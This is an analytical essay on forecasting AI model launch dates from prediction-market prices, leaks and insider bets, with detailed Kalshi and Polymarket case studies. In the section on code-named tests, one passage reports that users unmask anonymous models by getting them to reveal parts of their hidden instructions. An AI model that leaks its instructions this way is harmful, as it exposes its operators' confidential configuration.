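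GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mainly data protection law. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Claude 3 Opus had the longest delay of any model that was ranked highest at the time. Its web app reached the EU 71 days late, though European developers got the model through the API at the same time as Americans.

These rates are probably too high for a forecast made now, because GovAI found no publicly released model that was late or missing in the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. The rates also don't show how long regulation delays a model's first launch anywhere, because the researchers measured delays from the US release. A forecaster shouldn't take 11% off the probability that Americans can use a model by Friday to account for European law, though a question that requires access in Germany might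 need some reduction.

### Why a delay to training says little about next month

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was delaying its next generation of models. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect it against theft. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing the delay.

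Models go through further training and safety testing between pretraining and launch. Google had begun pretraining Gemini 4 by 21 July 2026 and put the first model of that family on sale on 13 October, at least 84 days after pretraining began. If Anthropic took 84 days from a 1 January start, its new model would launch in late March 2027. With a mid-November start, it would have launched in early February. The chance of a December 2026 launch was therefore close to zero before the announcement, and the delay hardly changed it.

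Anthropic could still launch models that it had already trained. The LessWrong commenter Archimedes wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining new models and would have spent the next few weeks on their later training anyway. If so, the pause could come shortly before a launch.

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and that this had delayed some launches. He did not name the models or give an end date. This second decision matters much more for the next few weeks because it affects models at the last stage before launch, when even a short delay can push their release past a contract's deadline.

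Press coverage made the two decisions easy to confuse. The ABC News headline *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) is accurate. Nolan (2026) correctly describes a delay to training, but the headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, suggests a finished model waiting for release. Constantin (2026) separates the two decisions in the text, but readers who saw only the headline, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, might expect a launch in January, when Anthropic had planned only to start training.

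Constantin also reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it in research to improve later models. This restriction covers only internal use, so it does not necessarily delay a public launch by two weeks. The most useful news for forecasting Anthropic's launches in December would be a statement that the misuse classifiers now meet the company's standard, because the paused models could then launch within days, as Astra did.

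## What market prices did at each stage

Traders raised their prices sharply when OpenAI cleared GPT-6 Astra for release. They correctly expected it within two weeks but seem to have been wrong about the exact day. They also twice gave Gemini 3.5 Pro about an even chance of a launch that didn't happen. Detailed price records cover only four models, far too few to show whether these markets are reliable.

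One way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* explains that zero is perfect and 0.25 is equivalent to a coin flip.

### Astra before and after its clearance

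In mid-August, about a week after OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, Polymarket traders expected Astra to launch in the second half of September. Their prices implied a 50% chance of launch by about 19 September, assuming the probability rose steadily between the 15 and 30 September deadlines. Astra launched on 4 September, roughly two weeks earlier.

| Deadline | Polymarket price in mid-August | Launched by then? | Squared error |
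|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August | 1% | No | Under 0.001 |
| 31 August | 13% | No | 0.017 |
| 15 September | 40% | Yes | 0.360 |
| 30 September | 78% | Yes | 0.048 |
| 31 October | 89% | Yes | 0.012 |

The average error is 0.09, much better than a coin flip. But all five rows depend on one launch date, so this is closer to one forecast than five. The first row was very easy to forecast because its deadline had almost passed.

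The price of a Kalshi contract on Astra launching before 18 September rose after OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Hari recorded the highest bid as 73 cents on the Monday night before the announcement, 82 cents on Tuesday evening and 93 cents on Wednesday morning. By 3:05 pm Eastern time on Wednesday, the contract was at 97 to 98 cents.

The slow rise is a little surprising. Fortune covered the post on Tuesday afternoon in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). The price still rose another 15 cents after Tuesday evening, even though OpenAI published nothing on Wednesday. Some traders may have read only headlines like Fortune's, which was about limits on access and could easily be mistaken for bad news about the launch.

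Anyone who bought at 82 cents that evening and held the contract would have made 18 cents within days, less a fee of about one cent. But if 82 cents is an accurate price, such a contract should pay out about four times in five, so one payout doesn't show that the price was too low.

GPT-5.5 is less well documented. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5*, reports that Polymarket's contract for a release by 23 April, the day the model came out, jumped from 61% to 86% around the launch. The contract for 30 June had already been at about 95%. As with Astra, traders were almost sure the model was coming soon but unsure of the exact day.

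### The price of a name

Kalshi's parallel contract on "a model called GPT-6 or greater" swung much more widely. Bids for a release before October were between 42 and 49 cents on Tuesday afternoon and evening, reached 61 cents by 4 am on Wednesday, and fell to 19 cents by 11 am. Then, in the ten minutes before 12:30 pm, the price jumped to between 83 and 85 cents, and by 3 pm it was in the high eighties. Traders were guessing what OpenAI would call the model, not changing their minds about the launch, since the Astra contracts stayed at 93 cents or higher throughout.

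Dividing the price of the GPT-6 contract by the price of the Astra contract gives traders' guess about the name. The GPT-6 contract would pay only if Astra came out before October and OpenAI called it GPT-6. The chance of both is the chance of the launch multiplied by the chance of the name if there was a launch. On Wednesday afternoon the GPT-6 contract stood at about 88 cents and the Astra contract at about 98.5 cents, so traders put the chance of the name at about 89%. Using the highest and lowest quotes instead of the midpoints gives a range of 88% to 91%.

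The same calculation is possible for earlier moments, but less exact. Hari gives no Tuesday evening or Wednesday morning price for Astra launching before October. That price should have been at least as high as the price for 18 September, so dividing by the 18 September price gives an upper limit.

| Time | GPT-6 price | Astra price | Implied chance of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August (Polymarket, by 15 September) | 20 cents | 40 cents | About 50% |
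| 1 September, evening | 42 to 49 cents | 82 cents | At most 60% |
| 2 September, 11 am | 19 cents | 93 cents or more | At most 20% |
| 2 September, 3:05 pm | 88 cents | 98.5 cents | 89% |

The August figure is the weakest. Orrery (2026), a site that tracks Polymarket contracts, shows a 20-cent gap between the buying and selling prices for GPT-6. If 20 cents was the midpoint, the chance of the name could have been anywhere from 25% to 75%.

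The method also assumes that no other model could be the first GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, so even if it had sold Astra without a number, either of those models could have triggered a payout on the GPT-6 contract before October. It seems unlikely that OpenAI would have numbered the smaller models and not the flagship, so the error is probably small.

The two Polymarket prices for 15 September, 87.5 and 97.7, gave a ratio of 90%, nearly equal to Kalshi's. But Polymarket's ratio should have been a bit higher, because a model called just "Astra" might have qualified under the looser naming rules in Struct's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?*.

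Hari found no official statement that explained the lunchtime jump. The only reporting on the name was a July story that OpenAI had not decided on it. Nearly 23,000 of the October contracts were traded between noon and 1 pm, while the number outstanding fell, which suggests that some buyers had bet on No and were closing those bets. Hari concluded that traders were reacting to one another and that a forecaster should stick to the base rate.

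The next day OpenAI called the model GPT-6 Astra, so the lunchtime buyers were right. Some of them may have had private information, or they may have been lucky. The morning's fall also had no public explanation, but it was in the wrong direction. A forecaster who followed every unexplained move would have been badly wrong at 11 am and nearly right at 12:30 pm.

### An AI panel that could not see the prices

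On the same Wednesday afternoon, Hari asked six AI models to forecast both sets of contracts. Hari gave them the rules and a dated list of events, but no prices. The table compares the median of their answers with the midpoint of Kalshi's buying and selling prices.

Hari published these figures before the launch, so they don't include the settlements. The launch on 4 September met the terms of all six contracts, and the Astra rules list "GPT-6 Astra" as a qualifying name. The errors below assume that Kalshi followed its rules and settled all six as Yes.

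| Contract | Panel | Kalshi | Panel's squared error | Kalshi's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra before 18 September | 66.5% | 97.5% | 0.112 | 0.001 |
| Astra before 1 October | 83.5% | 98.5% | 0.027 | Under 0.001 |
| GPT-6 before 16 September | 24% | 86.5% | 0.578 | 0.018 |
| GPT-6 before 1 October | 32% | 88% | 0.462 | 0.014 |
| GPT-6 before 1 November | 39% | 93% | 0.372 | 0.005 |
| GPT-6 before 2027 | 44.5% | 92.5% | 0.308 | 0.006 |

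The panel's average error was 0.31, worse than a coin flip, against 0.007 for Kalshi. Kalshi's win is much less decisive than those figures suggest, because the six rows cover only two questions, when Astra would launch and what OpenAI would call it, and most of the panel's error comes from the name. If OpenAI had sold the model as plain "Astra", the error on whether GPT-6 would launch before October would have been 0.77 for Kalshi and 0.10 for the panel.

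The time of day chosen for the comparison matters just as much. At 11 am that day, Kalshi's price of 19 cents would have scored 0.66 on the same contract, worse than the panel's 0.46.

The panel's forecast gave a 39% chance that the model would be named GPT-6. Doubt was reasonable because OpenAI's five official statements about the model had all called it Astra, and the company's two previous flagships were GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Only one of the six models' responses included an argument for the new number, which was that a company might use one to mark a milestone like reaching the critical level. A careful human with the same list might well have given a similar figure.

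The panel's caution about timing is harder to defend. All six models gave Astra at least a 76% chance of launching before October, but several cited a possible government review or the risk that a launch OpenAI describes as coming "soon" can be delayed. OpenAI had just said that the safeguards were sufficient for release, and the launch was two days away.

The panel responded to the news. On 21 August it gave GPT-6 about a 10% chance of launching before October, and on 2 September it gave 32%. Part of that rise may come from a change in method, because the panel priced each contract separately in August and priced them together in September.

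### The contract for 3 September

On the afternoon of 2 September, Polymarket traders gave Astra an 85.5% chance of release by the next day. They were right that OpenAI would act on 3 September, even though the company had said only "soon". But the general public didn't get the model that day.

Under Polymarket's rules, the contract should have settled as No, because Pro subscribers did not start getting Astra until about 15 hours after the deadline. With a No, the market price would have a squared error of 0.73, the largest of any price in this section.

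The market's settlement is unconfirmed. Yes holders could have cited headlines such as Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), though that article immediately says the launch was for customers in the Daybreak programme. Polymarket later described Astra's release as a limited preview, which also favours No.

The same traders gave Astra a 97.7% chance of release by 15 September and an 85.5% chance of release before 4 September. That left only a 12.2% chance for 4 to 15 September, when it launched.

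The 85.5% price implied that a restricted start was unlikely. To justify paying it, even a buyer certain that OpenAI would release Astra on 3 September had to think public access that day was at least 85.5% likely. Two months earlier, GPT-5.6 had spent 13 days in a restricted preview. The output of one of the six models on Hari's panel had also included the risk that limits on cyber access could push a truly public release past a deadline.

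### One announcement and two Mythos contracts

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and gave Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations the same day. *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) describes two sets of Kalshi contracts that seemed to be about this event but had different outcomes. One set was on when Anthropic would release "a model called Mythos". The other was on when it would release its next Mythos-tier model, and counted any model branded Mythos or Fable except the earlier Fable 5.

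The two sets of rules differ in which names count. Hari attributes the split to a clause about who may use the model, but both sets contain that clause, which is Kalshi's usual requirement of a public release.

| Model | Open to the public? | Name counts for "a model called Mythos"? | Name counts for the next Mythos-tier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | No | Yes | Yes |

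For a contract to resolve Yes, a model had to meet its requirements for both access and name. Fable 5.1 met both for the Mythos-tier contracts, so Kalshi closed the October and November contracts early and paid Yes holders that afternoon. The November contract had been at 89 cents before the news. Neither model met both requirements for the other set of contracts, so that set stayed open.

Some traders evidently bought before reading the rules. The contract on the launch of a model called Mythos before 2027 had last traded at 17 cents, on 12 August. Within an hour of the announcement, it traded as high as 39 cents and as low as 13. By about 6 pm Eastern time, buyers were offering 15 cents and sellers wanted 24, close to the price before the announcement.

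The buying and selling prices were a better guide to the chance than the most recent trade, because they were the prices at which people were still willing to deal. The most recent trade, at 25 cents, could be read as a rise in the chance to 25%, but it was for just 38 contracts.

Kalshi settled four deadlines for the public release of a model called Mythos, from 15 June to 1 September, as No. Mythos was still restricted in early December, so the next three deadlines also passed without a public release. On the evening of 1 September, their midpoint prices were 3.5 cents for October, 10.5 for November and 16 for December, which gives squared errors of 0.001, 0.011 and 0.026. The year-end contract has a few weeks left.

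Hari reached a similar figure for the year-end contract, about 21%, by multiplying an 85% chance of another Mythos-tier model before 2027 by a one-in-four chance that the public version would carry the Mythos name. Both numbers were rough guesses, and the second looks high because Anthropic had by then launched two models from this tier to the public and called both Fable.

Polymarket and Kalshi seem to have treated the 9 June launch differently. Struct's *Will OpenAI release an open source model before September?* lists Polymarket's contract on "a Claude Mythos model" by 9 June at 100% Yes, with $1.21 million traded. Anthropic launched Fable 5 that day and kept Mythos 5 restricted, so Polymarket presumably counted Fable 5 as a Mythos model. On Kalshi, a bet on the release of a model called Mythos before 15 June lost.

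### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Prices for Gemini 3.5 Pro stayed close to even after Google had missed its first deadline. Published articles quote two of them.

| When | Deadline | Price for Yes | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June 2026 | 30 June | 50 to 55% | No | 0.28 |
| Probably July 2026 | Before 1 August or 16 August | About 47% | No | 0.22 |

The first comes from the consumer guide *Gemini 3.5 Pro*. The odds were close to the labs' overall record of keeping promised windows.

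The second price is from a betting guide on a sailing league's website, SailGP's *Best AI Prediction Market Sites of 2026* (2026). It quotes Kalshi at 50 cents for Yes and 56 for No. These add up to more than a dollar because both are prices for buyers, and the midpoint for Yes is 47 cents. The guide gives the deadline as 1 August in one place and 16 August in another. It lists a contract on the best model "at the end of July", so the prices are probably from July.

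The price is hard to judge because the deadline is uncertain. If the deadline was 1 August, traders in late July saw a 47% chance of a launch within days, when Google was saying only that the model would come "as soon as it's ready". The same price would have been much less rash for a 16 August deadline, though buyers of Yes lost in either case.

Two losing bets at about even odds are weak evidence that traders were overconfident. If the prices were right and the two outcomes were independent, both would resolve to No about one time in four. The price had barely moved by July, which looks more doubtful because a missed date makes it more likely that a model will never launch, though a longer second window would explain it. Settling the matter would require Kalshi's prices through August and September, as Google's promises became vaguer and the model's cancellation approached.

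Comparing the three models at different stages gives a rough idea of how much traders cared about each kind of news. Three of the four windows below are about the same length.

| Model and date | What the public knew | Window | Price | Launched in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, mid-August | Named by OpenAI, with a safety warning | About 16 days | 13% | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro, mid-June | Promised for June, with a few business testers | About 15 days | 50 to 55% | No |
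| Astra, 1 September | Safeguards judged sufficient, "available soon" | 16 days | 82% | Yes |
| Mythos, 1 September | Vetted users only, no plan to open it | 29 days | 1 to 6% | No |

Traders gave far more weight to OpenAI's safety clearance than to Google's promise and business preview combined. There is only one example of each, so the difference may simply be that traders trusted OpenAI more than Google.

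### How accurate the exchanges are in general

A market is well calibrated if events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other price. A handful of launches is too few to test this. It would take about 60 independent launches to measure how often contracts priced at 80 cents pay out to within ten percentage points. The three biggest American labs launched 28 flagships in roughly 16 months. At that rate, 60 launches would take nearly three years, even if traders priced every one at exactly 80 cents.

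Broader studies measure accuracy but cover other subjects. Kalshi examined 2.3 million bets made on its exchange between 2021 and the middle of 2026. According to Semafor, it found a high degree of precision, particularly for economic and financial questions such as inflation and unemployment. Kalshi had an interest in this result because it was trying to win customers on Wall Street. Economic figures also usually come out on dates known in advance, so traders only have to forecast the number. Their accuracy on inflation is therefore weak evidence that they can predict when an AI model will be released.

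An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) is more independent of the exchanges, though its author runs a company that provides a rival product, AI forecasters. It examines the prices of 5,703 settled Kalshi and Polymarket contracts 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement, on subjects the author judged potentially useful. Among contracts that ran for at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate. Shorter contracts showed no statistically significant link between the amount of trading and accuracy.

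Many launch contracts run for only days or weeks, so heavy trading is little assurance that their prices are reliable. Traders had exchanged about 602,000 GPT-6 contracts on Kalshi by 2 September, yet one of the most heavily traded still rose from 19 cents to more than 80 in an hour and a half.

The method in Asterisk also fits launch contracts poorly because it uses prices from seven days before settlement, and the settlement date depends on the outcome. An exchange can settle a launch contract as soon as the model comes out, while a contract on a model that doesn't come out runs to its deadline. Nobody could have known at the time which day was seven days before settlement. A fairer test would take prices a fixed number of days after each contract opened or before its deadline.

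The analysis calls the AI contracts on both exchanges too low-quality to help anyone make a decision. Its main example is Kalshi's weekly contract on the best AI model, which depends on a popularity vote. That complaint doesn't apply to launch dates, which are a matter of fact even when a contract's rules are awkward.

Nobody seems to have published scores for forecasts of model releases on Metaculus, where people forecast without betting money, or Manifold, where they bet play money. These sites are also hard to compare with the two exchanges. Asterisk tried to make that comparison for questions in general and found too few that appeared on both kinds of site.

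### How well AI systems forecast dates

By the summer of 2026, some people were reporting large profits from AI forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes someone who said they had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by around 25%. The post treats such accounts as believable but allows that any one of them could be luck. People whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it, so these stories probably make AI forecasters look better than they are.

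Benchmark scores call for similar caution, because an AI model that can see a market's price can copy it. *The copier line* points out that ForecastBench, a widely used test of AI forecasters, includes the market's price in the prompt for the questions on its main ranking. A good score there may partly reflect the market's accuracy. Hari's panel wasn't given market prices, which makes its poor result on GPT-6 less embarrassing.

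The closest thing to a fair contest is FABENCH, a benchmark of 287 questions with known outcomes, introduced in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026). Each AI system had to answer as if the date were 1 July 2026. It could search only for material published before then, and the tools blocked prediction-market sites. One question was whether GPT-6 would be released by 30 September. GPT-6 Astra was among the systems answering, but there was no sign that it had learned outcomes in training.

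The five best systems had Brier scores of between about 0.17 and 0.19, only moderately better than a coin flip. On the 54 questions with a matching Polymarket contract, the best three did slightly better than the market price. Wang and colleagues found that search improved every system. They also found that, among other mistakes, systems sometimes trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, which matters a good deal for forecasting launches. A system that made this mistake in early September might have kept treating Astra as delayed after OpenAI had cleared it.

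FABENCH covers nine fields, from weather to politics, so even this result is mostly about subjects other than AI launches. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested date forecasts directly by asking six AI models when particular scientific advances would appear. On average, all six gave dates that were too late. GPT-5.4's typical guess was 6.5 months late for advances that came after its training data ended, and only 15% of those guesses were within three months of the true date.

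Some of that lateness comes from how Wu and colleagues chose their cases. Every advance in the test had appeared by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025. The right answer was never more than about seven months after the data ended, so a wrong guess could be years too late but only months too early. A test that included advances that never came would show whether AI models are really too pessimistic about timing. The choice of cases also matters for launch forecasts. Hari's panel was too cautious about Astra but might have done better than the traders on Gemini 3.5 Pro.

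## Leaks, anonymous tests and insider bets

Information about a model can get out before its lab announces anything. Labs test unreleased models in public under code names, and people who know a planned launch date sometimes tell reporters. Some of them may also bet on the date, which can move a market price before any news appears.

Leaks, anonymous tests and insider bets are of limited help to forecasters. In the four cases below that ended in a launch, the signal came between a few hours and about 11 days beforehand. Nobody seems to have tracked how often such signals are right.

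### Four ways that launches leak

| Signal | Case that ended in a launch | Time to launch | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test under a code name | Gemini 3 Flash, seen by 11 Dec 2025 | At least 6 days | Sonoma models, suspected of being Gemini 3 |
| Model name in code or a cloud console | Gemini 3 Pro, early Nov 2025 | About 11 days | "Gemini 3.0 Ultra", Sept 2025 |
| Document published too early | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | Hours | Claude Mythos, Mar 2026 |
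| Press report of a planned date | GPT-5.2, 5 Dec 2025 | 6 days | Orion, Oct 2024 |

Many code-named tests take place on LM Arena, a site where two unnamed models answer the same request and the user votes for the better answer. A lab that enters an unreleased model gets feedback from users without revealing what it is testing. TestingCatalog's *Google tests Gemini 3 Flash model on LM Arena* reported such a test by 11 December 2025, and Google launched Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December.

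Users try to work out who made anonymous models. According to the guide *stealth models*, one way is to ask a model to build a website about itself, because it often puts parts of its hidden instructions on the page. Outsiders have also published tools on GitHub for finding "riftrunner", which they thought was Gemini 3 Pro.

But most identifications are guesses, as the guide warns. A Chinese blog post, *Gemini-3即将发布了吗?* ("Is Gemini 3 about to be released?"), describes tests of two models called Sonoma. One wrote code so similar to Gemini's that it almost passed for Google's work, but *stealth models* attributes Sonoma to xAI. Even a correct identification doesn't establish the launch date, since a lab may be comparing several versions and may release none of them.

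According to the same guide, xAI runs these tests most often and Anthropic rarely runs them. The absence of an anonymous new model on LM Arena is therefore very weak evidence against a Claude launch.

Model names sometimes appear in software before a launch. A preview identifier for Gemini 3 Pro appeared in Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI developers, about 11 days before the model launched on 18 November 2025. But engineers also use made-up names when they test code, which may explain why "Gemini 3.0 Ultra" appeared in the public code of a Google programming tool in September 2025. The Google launches counted earlier include no model of that name.

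A finished announcement published too early is probably the most reliable leak, but it comes very late. GitHub, which also sells access to AI models, posted its GPT-5 announcement hours before OpenAI's launch. A draft is weaker evidence. In March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft post about Mythos where anyone could find it. The model was real, but in April only selected organisations got access.

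Press reports can be right about a lab's plan and still wrong about the date. The Verge reported on 5 December 2025 that OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.2 on 9 December, and it came out on 11 December. The report was off by only two days, but anyone who relied on it to bet on a release by 10 December would have lost. In October 2024, The Verge had reported that OpenAI planned to launch a model known as Orion by December. Altman dismissed the story, and OpenAI launched Orion as GPT-4.5 the following February.

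The lead times in the table are not typical. People remember these leaks because a launch soon followed, and they forget most of the code names and stray identifiers that were not followed by a launch.

### Bets before OpenAI launches

In the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that the company would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. The Information reported that four of them together made over $13,000. The bets raised suspicions of insider trading.

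The Verge's report makes these bets less suspicious than they look. Anyone who read it and allowed for a few days' delay had a good reason to buy the 13 December contract. The bettors' success therefore doesn't show that they had inside information, though they may have.

OpenAI has confirmed that in early 2026 it dismissed an employee who had used confidential information in connection with prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades, so the trades may not have involved launch dates.

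The same report describes an analysis of Polymarket trades by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, where anyone can see what each account, or wallet, has bought but not who owns it. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. Its criteria included account age, trading history and investment size. Several of the flagged bets were on the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

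The most striking cluster came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, when 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. One person can open 13 wallets, so the cluster may come from a single bettor, since 13 strangers are unlikely to have all had the same hunch. That bettor could have been an insider or a confident outsider hiding the size of the bet.

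A flag does not prove insider trading, because innocent people also open accounts to make one large bet. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, the owner of one flagged wallet bet that he would return as chief executive, and won over $16,000. Newspapers were already reporting talks about his return when the bet was made.

The share of flags that are correct depends on the number of innocent traders as much as on the quality of the screen. Suppose, for illustration, 1,000 wallets bet on a launch and 20 belong to insiders. A screen that catches 80% of the insiders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 16 insiders and 49 innocent traders, so only about a quarter of the flags are correct. Unusual Whales would need the real numbers to say how many of its 60 wallets belonged to insiders.

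Academic studies suggest that insider betting is a large problem across Polymarket. Joshua Mitts of Columbia University and Moran Ofir of the University of Haifa examined its contracts from February 2024 to February 2026. They found more than 210,000 suspicious bets, with a win rate of nearly 70% and total profits of about $143 million, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. Mitts says the scope of the problem is "open for debate".

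One reason for debate is how they chose the bets. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) points out that their screen uses a trade's profitability as well as its size and timing. Losing bets are therefore less likely to be flagged, which may explain some of the high win rate.

Insider trading seems most common on contracts about whether something will happen by a given date, which include bets on launches. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that such contracts accounted for 87.5% of documented insider cases on Polymarket. Nechepurenko's inventory has only eight cases, but the pattern makes sense because knowing the date is enough to win these contracts.

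### The case against a Google engineer

On 27 May 2026 US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Spagnuolo used confidential Google data to bet on search rankings on Polymarket, under the name AlphaRaccoon, and made about $1.2 million.

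The contracts concerned Google's Year in Search, an annual list of the most-searched people and topics. Prosecutors say the account risked about $2.75 million on roughly 25 outcomes between 15 October and 4 December 2025. According to *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, Spagnuolo allegedly first bet on Kendrick Lamar to be the most-searched person, then switched to the singer d4vd after Google's internal data changed.

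Most of the money was bet on outcomes not happening. *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info* (Lee, 2026) quotes the complaint, which lists four bets against famous people totaling $2.23 million, or 81% of all the money bet. A lab employee who knew that a launch had slipped could likewise profit by buying No, so an unexplained fall in a launch contract's price deserves as much attention as a rise.

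Gizmodo reported in December 2025 that the AlphaRaccoon account had also made over $150,000 by picking the exact day in November when Google would release Gemini 3. The charges concern the search rankings, and the prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention Gemini. Nobody has shown that the Gemini profit came from inside information.

Spagnuolo did not enter a plea at the first hearing, and the court set bond at $2.25 million, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). On 2 September the defence asked the court to dismiss the charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), quoting Wired, describes three arguments:

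- The bets were ordinary gambling and not swaps, a type of financial contract that US commodities law covers.
- US law does not reach a foreigner who bets from Zurich on a platform run from outside the country.
- The search data had no commercial value to Google.

No ruling on that motion had come to light by early December 2026, so all of the government's claims remain allegations.

Two other cases in Manhattan's federal court are relevant to the first argument. In October a judge was considering whether a former soldier's bet on the removal of Venezuela's president was insider trading (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). In November a judge ruled that sports contracts on another exchange were not swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). That ruling may encourage the defence, but it concerned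 sports and doesn't bind the judge in the Google case.

Sidley thinks the swap argument is harder for prosecutors here than in the soldier's case, because a change of government in Venezuela could affect oil prices, while search rankings mainly affect Google's own revenue. A case about a model launch might fall between the two, since there is some evidence that major launches move share prices. The value of the information matters too. In 2025 an appeals court threw out a similar wire fraud conviction because the jury had not been told that confidential information must have commercial value to count as property. A flagship model's launch date would probably meet that requirement more easily than a list of popular searches.

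An employee can be disciplined for a bet without breaking any law. heise's *Insider Trading* reports that Google told ABC News that all its employees could access the data, but that betting on it was a serious breach of company policy. Google put Spagnuolo on leave.

### Do insider bets make prices better?

The argument for allowing insider bets is that markets exist to forecast events, and insiders know what will happen. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, who once praised the site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". If an OpenAI employee buys Yes at 40 cents and pushes the price to 80, everyone watching gets a better forecast of the launch.

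This argument is right about the direction of the price, but the improvement may come too late to be useful. The new wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser appeared within 40 hours of its launch. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, by Mitts and Ofir, reports that one suspected insider placed a first trade on the February 2026 US-Israeli strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke. Insiders have a reason to wait, because an early bet ties up money and a plan can still change. Their bets may not help someone who needs a forecast two weeks ahead.

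Insiders also cost the people who trade with them money. Dubach warns in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that insiders could drive away ordinary traders and the firms that always stand ready to buy and sell. Nechepurenko cites a standard economic model from 1985 that shows how this works. For example, a dealer might think a launch has a 50% chance, while one trader in ten is an insider who knows the answer and the rest buy or sell Yes at random.

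If the launch is coming, 55% of orders will be to buy, because the insiders, who are 10% of traders, will all buy and so will half of the other 90%. If it isn't coming, 45% of orders will be to buy. An order to buy therefore raises the chance of a launch from 50% to 55%, so the dealer has to charge at least 55 cents for Yes to avoid losing money. Similarly, the dealer can pay no more than 45 cents to someone selling. If three traders in ten are insiders, the prices become 65 and 35 cents. Ordinary traders then pay far more to take part, and many will leave. With fewer of them, insiders have less to gain, and the price becomes a less reliable guide on days when no insider is trading.

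Because wallets are public, traders without inside information can also copy any wallet that looks like an insider's. Dubach notes that these copiers amplify the trades they imitate. The price then rises further than the original bet justified. A trader could even open new wallets and place conspicuous bets to attract copiers, then sell to them at a profit.

The exchanges have moved closer to their critics' position. Polymarket now prohibits insider trading, and Kalshi says it has opened 200 investigations into suspicious trades, according to heise. In June 2026 a leading platform said it would require some users to verify their employer before trading in markets that are especially open to abuse, Sidley reports.

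On balance, the case for tolerating insider trading in launch contracts looks weak. The public would learn the date within days anyway, and honest traders would lose money to insiders in exchange for the early notice.

### Reading a price move that has no public explanation

When the price of a launch contract jumps without any news, insider trading is only one possible cause. A trader may have found a code name or a foreign report that others missed, or one large order may have hit a market with few sellers. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* cites a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts in which 3.14%, about 54,000, were responsible for most of the movement in prices towards the right answer. The study identified 1,950 accounts as possible insiders. Skilled outsiders therefore seem to be far more numerous than insiders, though an insider may bet more.

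Comparing price changes across contracts with different deadlines can help narrow down the cause. Someone who knows that a model will launch on Thursday gains most from buying the contract that expires this week, because it is the cheapest. A jump in that contract's price while later ones barely change is therefore consistent with trading on information about the date. If prices rise for every deadline, traders may have become more confident that the model will come out at all.

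On 28 November 2025, Polymarket prices implied a 9% chance that Google would release Gemini 3 Flash by 15 December and a 91% chance by 31 December, or an 82% chance of a launch between those dates. ChainCatcher's *Suspected Google insider leaks the release deadline for Gemini 3.0 Flash* (2025) identified three accounts with large bets on that window, though such bets don't prove inside knowledge. One account had bet $14,000, and its only earlier trade was a winning bet on another Gemini model. Another had bet more than $50,000 after five earlier trades that averaged under $50.

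The launch on 17 December fell inside the window. An outsider who copied the accounts on 28 November would have been right but gained little, because the price already implied an 82% chance. The accounts had bought earlier, and one was more than 40% ahead by then. Their histories are suspicious, but a well-informed outsider might also have guessed a window covering half of December.

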